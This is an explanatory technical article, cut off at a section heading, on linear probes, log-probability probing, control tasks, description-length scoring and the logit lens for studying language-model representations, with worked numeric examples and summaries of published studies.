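# Log-probability probing and linear probing of neural network representations

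## What linear probes and log-probabilities measure

Linear probing and log-probability probing are two ways to find out what information a trained neural network holds about its input. In linear probing, a researcher uses the numbers the network computes on the way to its output to train a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a statement is true. In log-probability probing, the researcher compares the probabilities the network itself assigns to different answers, without training a classifier. Most of this work concerns language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text.

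Probing classifiers were most popular between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. Researchers in those years trained classifiers to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from the layers of language models. The survey warns that researchers still need to think carefully about what the mere presence of information in a network implies. Much of the interest in log-probabilities comes from this concern.

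### From layers to log-probabilities

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that list step by step, mixing in information from the tokens that came before. The list that the network holds for one token position after a given layer is a *hidden state*. The smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers and 32,000 tokens. (Both sets of figures come from *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading*, which used the two models to simulate human readers.)

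To predict the next token, the network multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix called the *unembedding*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every token thereby gets a score, its *logit*. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, so the network passes them through the *softmax* function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(logit i) / Σₖ exp(logit k)

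The *log-probability* of a token is the logarithm of p(i), which works out as its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. When one subtracts the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes", the shared term cancels and only the two logits remain. Each logit is a row of the unembedding multiplied by the hidden state, so

log p(yes) − log p(no) = (u_yes − u_no) · h

where h is the final hidden state, after a rescaling step called normalisation, and u_yes and u_no are the two rows. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A difference of 1 nat makes one answer about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and 2.3 nats make it about ten times as probable. For an answer several tokens long, the log-probability is the sum over its tokens, each one conditional on the text before it.

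### The linear probe

A linear probe has almost the same form. It takes a hidden state h from some layer and computes softmax(Wh + b), where the matrix W has one row per class of the property in question and b adds a constant for each class. The difference lies in where the numbers come from. Training produced the unembedding along with the rest of the network, whereas the researcher fits W and b afterwards, on labelled examples, and leaves the network frozen. The fitting minimises the cross-entropy loss, which *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) gives as

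L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to class i. The loss for a single example is therefore the negative log-probability of the correct label.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes for monitoring image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. No layer can add information about an image that the layer before it lacked, but deeper layers are more useful for telling what the image shows. Their explanation was that a network distils information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and a linear probe measures how far this process has advanced. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, their probes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31%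 after the sixteenth, with one tiny rise in the error rate along the way. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

In one experiment on a network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on layers with random, untrained weights reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything about the property being probed.

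Scores also depend on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white were only 62–75% accurate. When probes on the same kind of hidden states classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher who tested only black and white might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

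### Three quantities under one name

*Schrödinger's tree*, a paper on syntax in neural language models, treats a model's output probabilities as its behaviour and its hidden states as its representation, and uses "probing" only for the study of hidden states. Other papers use the word for the study of either. The phrase "log-probability probing" seems to have no settled definition, though two papers from 2026 come close to defining it.

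*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents go about everyday tasks, describes a "question-only log-probability probe". The procedure gives a model a question without any answer options and then feeds it the full written definition of each candidate label, as if the model had produced that text. This is *teacher forcing*. The score of a label is the mean log-probability per token of its definition:

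s = (1/n) Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

where q is the question and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the definition. A plain sum would favour short definitions. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) does use a sum, in what it calls a "teacher-forced log-probability probe". The study concerns phrases planted in a model's training data and tests whether a later attempt to remove them worked. Its probe supplies the first six words of a phrase and adds up the log-probabilities of the rest. The alternative would be to let the model generate its likeliest continuation and check for a match, but a failed match could then reflect the length or style of the prompt instead of a loss of the memory.

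Log-probability probing most commonly means measuring the **log-probability of an answer at the output**, as both papers do. *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) "probes" Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters this way, taking the answer option with the highest log-probability as the model's choice. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses 192 passages in which an object moves from one place to another. For each passage, the study subtracts the log-probability of the end location ("basket") from that of the start location ("box").

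Even a one-word answer may correspond to several tokens, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, so researchers must decide which ones to count. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting false statements about images, sums the probabilities of five spellings of "True" before taking the logarithm, and does the same for "False".

A researcher can also read the **log-probability of an answer at an intermediate layer**, by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to a hidden state from the middle of the network. This is the logit lens, which the post *interpreting GPT* introduced. In the notation of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models produce words that their instructions forbid, the probability of a word X at layer ℓ is

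P(X) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)) at X

with W_U for the unembedding. At the last layer this reproduces the model's real output. Everywhere else it estimates what the output would be if the network stopped there, and that takes an assumption, because the network never applies its unembedding to those states. Lee and colleagues make a related complaint about theory: proofs that softmax prediction leads to linear structure cover only the final hidden state, and papers that cite them for the middle of a network go beyond what anyone has proved.

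The **log-likelihood of labels under a trained probe** is computed from the probe's probabilities. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) scores a representation by the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the true labels given the hidden states, averaged over the probe's possible settings. This measure is closely related to description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. A high value means that the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states, but it doesn't show how probable any answer is under the language model.

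Some methods combine the two. *The First to Know* (2024) trains a linear probe on a vision-language model's scores for all vocabulary tokens at the first position of the answer. Log-probabilities worked about as well as raw logits as input to the probe, and plain probabilities did markedly worse. A paper that mentions both probes and log-probabilities may therefore mean several things, so the reader has to check which probability it computes and whether it trains a classifier on labels.

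### An example with two tokens

A model with a two-token vocabulary can show how linear probes and log-probabilities differ. Its final hidden state is h = (2, 1, 0.5), ignoring normalisation. The unembedding rows are (0.5, −0.2, 0) for "yes" and (0.1, 0.4, 0) for "no".

- logit of "yes": 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.8
- logit of "no": 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.6

Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, with log-probabilities of −0.598 and −0.798. The difference is 0.2 nats in favour of "yes". Multiplying h by the difference of the two rows, (0.4, −0.6, 0), gives the same result without softmax.

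Changing the third coordinate from 0.5 to −0.5 does not affect the logits or the log-probability difference, because both rows have a zero in that place. But suppose a probe trained to detect some property has weights (0, 0, 1) and a decision boundary at zero. The same change would reverse its classification. Raising the second coordinate from 1 to 2 lowers the log-probability difference to −0.4, making "no" the more likely answer, but does not change the probe's output.

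Real models show a milder version of this. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion that did or did not follow from the premises. The model answered YES to every one, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states, tested on types of argument absent from the probe's training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a random valid case scores higher than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing. The difference between the YES and NO logits reached an AUC of 0.887 without any training. This difference ranked the conclusions fairly well, but it favoured YES on every problem, and the centre of its distribution was 4.6 standard deviations from zero. Fitting a single threshold to the difference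 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

So most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already present in the output probabilities. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the logit difference shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to diagnose failures. If the logit difference ranks the cases well but the answers are useless, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe does well, the representation contains the information but the output direction doesn't capture it, as with the third coordinate above. If neither does well, a linear probe has nothing to recover. Their test on long paths through a grid came close to this last case, with scores of 0.54 for the logit difference and 0.58 for the probe.

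This result bears on many claims that models encode more knowledge than their answers show. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that the hidden states of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, separate rare facts at 84%, while its answers reach only 54%. These figures come from different kinds of test, so the 30-point difference does not measure how much information is lost. A gap between probe and answer also doesn't show where the loss happens, which can only be found by examining the probabilities in between.

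### Why researchers replace the probe

The practical advantage of a log-probability comparison is that it needs no training set, whereas a probe must be trained on many labelled examples before it can measure anything. The comparison needs only candidate answers, plus the correct one if the aim is to score the model, and it can run on a few dozen items.

A deeper problem is that a probe trained on those labels may learn the task itself, using cues in the hidden states that the network never combined into a representation of the property. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the risk of crediting a model with a linguistic ability that came from the probing data. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random, and with *selectivity*, the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control. Reading the model's own log-probabilities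 avoids the problem because no part of the readout is trained on the labels.

Log-probabilities also show how strongly a model favors one answer over another, which a single written answer does not. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* revisited a claim that language models misunderstand simple sentences. It found that Llama-2-70B gave the correct reply a higher log-probability than the wrong one on every item, although its free-form answers had looked much worse. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) makes a similar point about questionnaires on values, where text sampled from a model can miss the nuance of the underlying probabilities.

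Log-probabilities are also directly tied to what the model outputs. If the decoder can choose only between two tokens, the sign of their log-probability difference determines the answer. The tie is weaker in free generation. Villuri and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 free responses. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models fail to express, found that picking the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely answer, even when answers are short. Its experiments therefore compare probes with the probability of the complete answer, a stronger baseline than the generated text.

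The task and the level of access to a model can limit which method researchers can use. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trains linear probes for text classification but uses the logit lens for question answering and translation, which have no short list of classes. When a company offers its model only as a service, outsiders can't see the hidden states and may have access only to output log-probabilities. Some services don't provide even those. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* had to leave out Google's Gemini because its interface did not expose log-probabilities.

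Log-probability probing can't detect a property that has no answer token. For example, a hidden state may encode the depth of a word in a sentence's parse tree, but no next token in ordinary text corresponds to that depth. Researchers can train a linear probe to test for it if they have labels.

One can of course append a question to the text and read the answer tokens, but the score then depends on how well the model handles the question, and the hidden state under study is no longer the original one. *All or None* (2024) works out a condition under which the detour does no harm. Write h(s) for the final hidden state after a text s, and h(s+q) for the state after the same text with question q added. Suppose that, along the directions that distinguish the answers, h(s+q) equals A·h(s) + a for some fixed matrix A and vector a. The log-probability difference between answers i and j is then

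(uᵢ − uⱼ) · (A·h(s) + a)

and this is a linear probe on the original state h(s), with weights that come from the model instead of from labelled data. Where the condition holds, asking the model and probing it are the same measurement. Whether it holds for a given model and question is something to test.

### Decodable and used

A property is *decodable* from a hidden state if a specified kind of readout can recover it. The network *uses* the property if the property has a causal effect on the output. In the two-token example, the third coordinate was perfectly decodable but had no effect on the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, treats probing as a tool for locating information, not for establishing what causes a model's behaviour.

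Linear probes and log-probabilities can give very different results after unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget part of its training data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a probe to recognise memorised text from hidden states. On a small transformer that had learned one planted sentence, five published unlearning methods left the probe's score at a perfect 1.000. Four of them did the same on Pythia-70M, a small public language model, while shifting its output by as much as 62 nats. Someone who checked only the output would have concluded that the model had forgotten the text. Both models are very small, and the probe's success does not prove that the memory still influences anything.

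Log-probabilities and probes can't be neatly divided into measures of what a model uses and measures of what is present in it. An output log-probability is the result of the whole computation, so it doesn't show which hidden state was responsible. A reading at an intermediate layer is itself a form of decoding, and later layers can undo what it finds. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, when a model successfully obeyed an instruction to avoid a word, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 of 28 and then fell, so the logit lens would have pointed to the wrong outcome at layer 25. Among the cases where the word was otherwise very likely, its probability ended at 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction.

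Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires a *controlled perturbation*, which changes one chosen thing and holds the rest fixed. The change can be made to the input. Villuri and colleagues created each invalid conclusion by making a single edit to a valid one, such as reversing a negation or swapping two nouns to change the meaning while keeping the same words. If a readout changes between the two versions, it is sensitive to that edit. But editing the text alters the hidden states at every layer from that token onward, so the edit by itself cannot show where in the network the difference matters.

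The other option is to leave the input alone and alter a hidden state at one layer and one position, as with the flipped coordinate above. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the state with the matching one from a run on another input and measures the change in the log-probability difference. A change shows that the output depends on that particular state. Lee and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that a linear probe can measure a concept from the hypothesis that adding a vector to the hidden state can change it. A proof connects the two hypotheses for the last layer only, under a suitable choice of geometry. For earlier layers the connection is an empirical question, and an artificial edit may create a hidden state that no real input would produce.

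## Scoring probes by likelihood when accuracy stops telling layers apart

A researcher who distrusts a probe's accuracy can score the same probe by likelihood instead. Accuracy measures how many labels the probe gets right. A likelihood score adds up the log-probability that the trained probe, not the language model, gives to each correct label, so it also depends on how confident the probe is.

Scoring probes by likelihood as well as accuracy is useful because accuracy is often almost the same at every layer, and sometimes almost the same for a real property and for random labels.

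### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem while still scoring probes by accuracy. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of context-free word vectors (layer 0) and two further layers that use context. Their probes assigned each word in a corpus one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might become a preposition throughout the corpus. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

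A linear probe on ELMo's layer 1 was right 97.2% of the time on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate, but it could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with 1,000 hidden units did better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

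Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, at 96.6%, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which lets a probe there rely more on memorised words. They also put untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors. A probe on these layers had an accuracy of 96.3%, almost the same as on layer 2, but a selectivity of 20.6. Judged by accuracy alone, layer 2 would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

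A weakness of control tasks is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the mistaken assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. This seems right, because a control label is a function of word identity, which hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers relies on this dependence, since control labels were harder to memorise from layer 2 with the same kind of probe.

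Control tasks remain a standard check, recommended by Barez and colleagues, and researchers now design them around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Success is more common early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

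Selectivity, a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a control probe, doesn't help tell layers apart when the control's accuracy is the same at every layer, because subtracting a constant leaves the gaps between layers unchanged. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes at every layer of networks that had learned artificial tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). The controls stayed within 0.003 of their baseline at every layer, while the real probes were at or near 100% on two of the three tasks.

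### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the hidden states. If the sender and receiver both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, the sender can transmit that label in about −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1 takes no bits, and a label with probability one half takes one bit.

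Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, however, so the score has to include the cost of conveying it. The *online code* does this indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels that Bob now has.
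4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and both then retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels and i runs from 1 to S−1. In Voita and Titov's experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, the next ended at 0.2%, then 0.4%, and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%. A short code therefore requires a probe that learns from few examples and gives the correct labels high probability.

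Suppose Alice has eight binary labels to send, using representations from either layer A or layer B. She sends the first four at 1 bit each, for a total of 4 bits with either layer. She and the receiver then each train the same probe on those labels. The probe predicts the last four labels correctly with either layer, but it gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 at layer A and 0.6 at layer B.

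- Layer A: 4 + 4 × (−log₂ 0.9) = 4 + 4 × 0.152 ≈ 4.6 bits
- Layer B: 4 + 4 × (−log₂ 0.6) = 4 + 4 × 0.737 ≈ 6.9 bits

Accuracy on the last four labels is 100% for both layers. Without a probe, the eight labels would take 8 bits to encode, so layer A saves about 3.4 bits and layer B about 1.1. The score also penalizes misplaced confidence. If the probe gave a true label a probability of 0.01, that label alone would take 6.6 bits, almost as much as all eight labels at layer B.

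Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a larger probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). This makes sense because layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The probe can easily look up a word's random tag from that vector, since the tag never changes, but the word's real part of speech can vary with context. The code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

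Code length also separated the two upper layers, whose accuracies were so close that their order depended on the random seed. Layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31% with one seed, but with another they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The online codes were 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 115 kilobits for layer 2, and the gap held across seeds. That is roughly 0.10 and 0.12 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits for sending a tag without a probe.

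A second method, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and prunes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels. On layer 0, the real tags needed a much simpler rule than the random tags. The pruned probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for real tags, and 214 and 137 for random tags.

The variational and online codes, which Voita and Titov present as interchangeable, agree for parts of speech. But in a further experiment on seven tasks, the codes rank ELMo's two upper layers in opposite orders on two of the tasks. For named entities, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 (27 kilobits against 30), while the online code is shorter at layer 2 (26 against 27). Differences this small do not justify ranking one layer above another.

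### Usable information

Code length is based on the idea that some representations make a property easier to extract than others. Ordinary information theory does not account for this difference. By its measure, an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, build on a theory that limits the reader. One first chooses a set V of permitted probes, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about a property Y after seeing a representation R is then

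H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f(y | r) that any probe f in V can reach

and the *usable information* is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R), where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of a probe that sees no representation. If V contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, usable information can rise from one layer to the next, because the network's computation can make a property linearly readable. In practice a researcher estimates H_V(Y | R) by training a probe and measuring its cross-entropy on held-out examples. Unlike the online code, the quantity does not depend on how much data the probe needs.

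The paper's main contribution concerns baselines. Researchers often subtract the score of a probe on plain word vectors from the score of a probe on a layer. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, a blog post about the paper, Hewitt shows how this can mislead. His example sentence uses the word "record" once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe on word vectors has to tag both the same way and gets 75% of the words right. He then imagines a representation that encodes the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way. On its own it scores 25%, 50 points below the baseline, even though it encodes exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

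*Conditional probing* gives the probe both inputs. One probe sees the baseline vector B joined to the representation R, another sees B joined to a vector of zeros, and the score is the difference:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

In the example, this is +25 points. When we measure performance by log-probability, it estimates the usable information in R that is not already available from B.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo with linear probes, using layer 0 as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, a smaller drop, so part of the apparent loss at layer 2 was a loss of word identity. In RoBERTa, which has 12 contextual layers, part-of-speech information seemed to fade towards the top, but the part not available from the word vectors persisted much deeper.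 Conditioning did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

ELMo's layer 1 does slightly better than layer 2 for parts of speech by accuracy, code length and conditional information, and only selectivity favours layer 2. The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable because the experiments used different probes and two different corpora. Conditional probing supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about word identity, but not the idea that layer 2 is better.

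### How powerful a probe should be

All these scores depend on the choice of probe, and researchers disagree about which kind to use. Alain and Bengio, and later Hewitt and Liang, favoured simple probes because their success owes more to the representation. Others argue for the most expressive probe available, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this view to a 2020 paper by Pimentel and colleagues, who treated probing as estimating mutual information. The input text always has at least as much mutual information with the property being probed as a hidden state does, and Pimentel and colleagues accepted that probing in this sense therefore has little meaning. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong target.

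Evidence is mixed on whether more complex probes recover more information. On grammatical dependencies, Hewitt and Liang's more complex probes stayed more accurate even after tuning for selectivity, with 92.8% for the best of them against 91.0% for the simplest, so a simple function probably could not extract some of that information. Some properties are also encoded in ways that no linear probe can recover. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers, where a flat boundary can't separate an inner layer from an outer one. But in one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored higher than a nonlinear one, at 0.560 against 0.525.

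A restricted probe is better for comparing layers, provided that the researcher reports the restriction as part of the result. A very powerful probe with enough data could in principle recover a property from the raw text, so its success is little evidence of what a layer has contributed. Hewitt and colleagues treat the type of probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. They point out that measuring description length still requires this choice, because Alice and Bob must agree on a type of probe.

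One can also check whether a conclusion holds when the probe changes. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) does this for image classifiers, starting with a linear decoder and adding nonlinear parts of increasing width. Its score is the share of variance in a layer's input that a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. This score doesn't use likelihood, but it also depends on the decoder. In layers that compress their input, wider decoders kept recovering more, so the absolute scores are only lower bounds. The comparison between trained and random layers was much more stable. The linear and widest decoders agreed on whether the trained layer scored higher in 18 of 20 cases.

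### Two cases of high accuracy everywhere

In two studies from 2026, probe accuracy hardly varies between layers. Each supplements accuracy with a different measure, but neither uses a likelihood score.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message. They wrote 20 prompts in five categories: minimal, persona, safety, format and subject area. They ran 100 queries with and without each prompt on 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and took the difference between the two hidden states at every layer. They then used a linear probe to predict the prompt's category from this difference. The probe's accuracy was above 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, compared with a chance level of 21%.

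Usama and Chang measured geometry with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of hidden states differ only by rotation and uniform rescaling. They counted a layer as changed if the prompt lowered CKA below 0.95. On average, persona prompts changed 50.3% of the layers, safety prompts 7.3% and minimal prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" 4.9%. They conclude that the models encode safety instructions at every layer without reorganising their computation in response.

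The measurements support a narrower claim. The paper proves that small changes barely affect CKA, because their first-order effects cancel. A small shift in a consistent direction can be enough for a linear probe, so high accuracy and a CKA near 1 can occur together without any special mechanism. The probe's labels are also coarse. The safety category includes the prompt "You have no restrictions", so a probe could score 100% without distinguishing an order to refuse from permission to answer anything. A control task with random categories would have been informative, because with only 19 non-empty prompts, a probe could probably learn those categories too by recognising each prompt's wording.

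Usama and Chang tested whether the changed layers affect the output. They replaced the states at the five most affected layers with states from a run without the prompt, and in 16 of 17 models this altered the output more than the same replacement at the five least affected layers. The test measured how much of a reply to a programming question looked like code, so it is weak evidence about safety prompts.

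In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested linear probes on 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B, a small language model with 16 layers, from the first 36,000 steps of its training. The probes had to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Their mean accuracy was about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there. A classifier that saw only which words occurred reached 86% on these pairs, so vocabulary alone can account for much of the probes' accuracy.

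*Fragility* measures how easily noise lowers a probe's accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson trains a probe on clean hidden states, then tests it on hidden states with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and a longer version adds 30 and 100. The *critical noise* of a layer is the first σ at which accuracy drops below 60%. A low value means the layer is fragile.

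A linear probe's accuracy under noise depends on how far the hidden states lie from the decision boundary. Suppose every state lies on the correct side of the boundary, 2 units away at one layer and 0.25 units away at another. Without noise, both probes are 100% accurate. At σ = 1, the first is still right about 98% of the time, while the second falls to just under 60%. The critical noise on this scale is 10 for the first layer and 1 for the second.

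The amount of noise a layer tolerates also depends on the size of its activations. If a layer's hidden states were all eight times as large, the distances and the tolerable noise would be eight times as large too, but the classes would separate no better. In OLMo-2 1B, activations grow about eightfold from early to late layers, and at step 36,000 the late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as the early ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same size, the ratio was about 2, and even that remainder may come from other differences in geometry. Raw critical noise had also fallen from 18.3 to 4.7 after step 4,000, but the rescaled value was nearly flat, at 13.8 and 15.0.

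A comparison of training texts gave a more robust result. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the model on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74%, 75% and 75%, respectively, while mean critical noise was 7.38, 5.63 and 6.94. The model trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, with dips at 10 of 16 layers, compared with 6 or 7 for the others. Correcting for scale preserved the order but shrank the effect by about two thirds. The 95% interval for the difference between the repeated-statements and fables models was then 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

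### What likelihood repairs

A likelihood score would avoid some of the problems with scale. If all hidden states at a layer become eight times larger, a linear probe with weights one-eighth as large gives every label the same probability as before. The score stays exactly the same only if training does not penalize large weights.

Likelihood can also saturate. When a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, a probe can push the probability of every correct label towards 1 by scaling up its weights, so H_V(Y | R) is zero and usable information is at its maximum at every such layer. The online code can still distinguish these layers, because a probe may need 50 examples to find the boundary at one layer and 5,000 at another. Description length is therefore more useful than usable information for properties that probes decode almost perfectly.

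Both scores measure how easily a probe can extract information, but neither shows whether the network uses it. The third coordinate in the two-token example would have a short code even though it had no effect on the answer. Hewitt accepts this limit and counts a property as known to a network if the network makes it easier to predict, whether or not the output depends on it. He argues that people adapt the same network to many tasks, and an adapted version may depend on information that the original output did not. This is a fair defence of probing as a way to study what information a network could provide, but it does not help explain a particular model's output.

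## Reading the model's own log-probabilities at each layer

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to the hidden states of earlier layers, so researchers can track how an answer develops across layers without training a probe. It is least reliable in the early layers, and several newer methods are designed to correct it there.

### The procedure

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state:

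h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The final state is therefore the state after layer ℓ plus all the later updates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those later updates to zero. To use the lens, a researcher runs the model on a text, saves the hidden state after each layer at the position just before the token of interest, and decodes each saved state as if it were the final state.

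The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2, where the readings moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. In one example the text broke off at "an aut". The middle layers favoured "oreceptor", and later ones settled on "oregressive".

### A linear probe with fixed weights

Let q_ℓ(x) be the probability that the lens gives token x at layer ℓ, and u_x that token's row of the unembedding. For two tokens a and b, the softmax total cancels, just as it does at the output:

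log q_ℓ(a) − log q_ℓ(b) = (u_a − u_b) · norm(h_ℓ)

A logistic probe that separates the same two answers computes

log p(a) − log p(b) = w · norm(h_ℓ) + c

The logit lens is this probe with w fixed at u_a − u_b and c at zero. Normalisation divides each state by a measure of its own size, so the lens is not linear in the raw state. Both formulas therefore use the normalised state.

Suppose a researcher fits w and c to labelled examples by maximum likelihood, with no penalty on large weights. The possible settings include the lens's own, so if the fit finds the best one, the probe's loss on the training examples can't be higher than the lens's. The probe can still get more labels wrong than the lens, even if its overall likelihood is higher.

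The guarantee also does not extend to new data. For example, the lens might give log-probability differences of +3 and +2 on two training examples whose right answer is "yes", and +1 and +0.5 on two whose right answer is "no". It answers "yes" on all four, with an average loss of 0.62 nats. A probe that keeps the lens's w and sets c to −1.5 gets all four right, with an average loss of 0.37. On a new "yes" example with a difference of +1.2, the lens is right, with a loss of 0.26, but the probe shifts the difference to −0.3 and is wrong, with a loss of 0.85.

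That probe changed only one number, and Villuri and colleagues also adjusted only c when they fitted a threshold to the difference between the YES and NO logits. A full probe on a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers fits 4,097 parameters. Given 500 training examples, it can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. The lens has no parameters to fit, so its score on a labelled sample is a fair estimate of its score on similar new examples.

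### Why a low reading does not show absence

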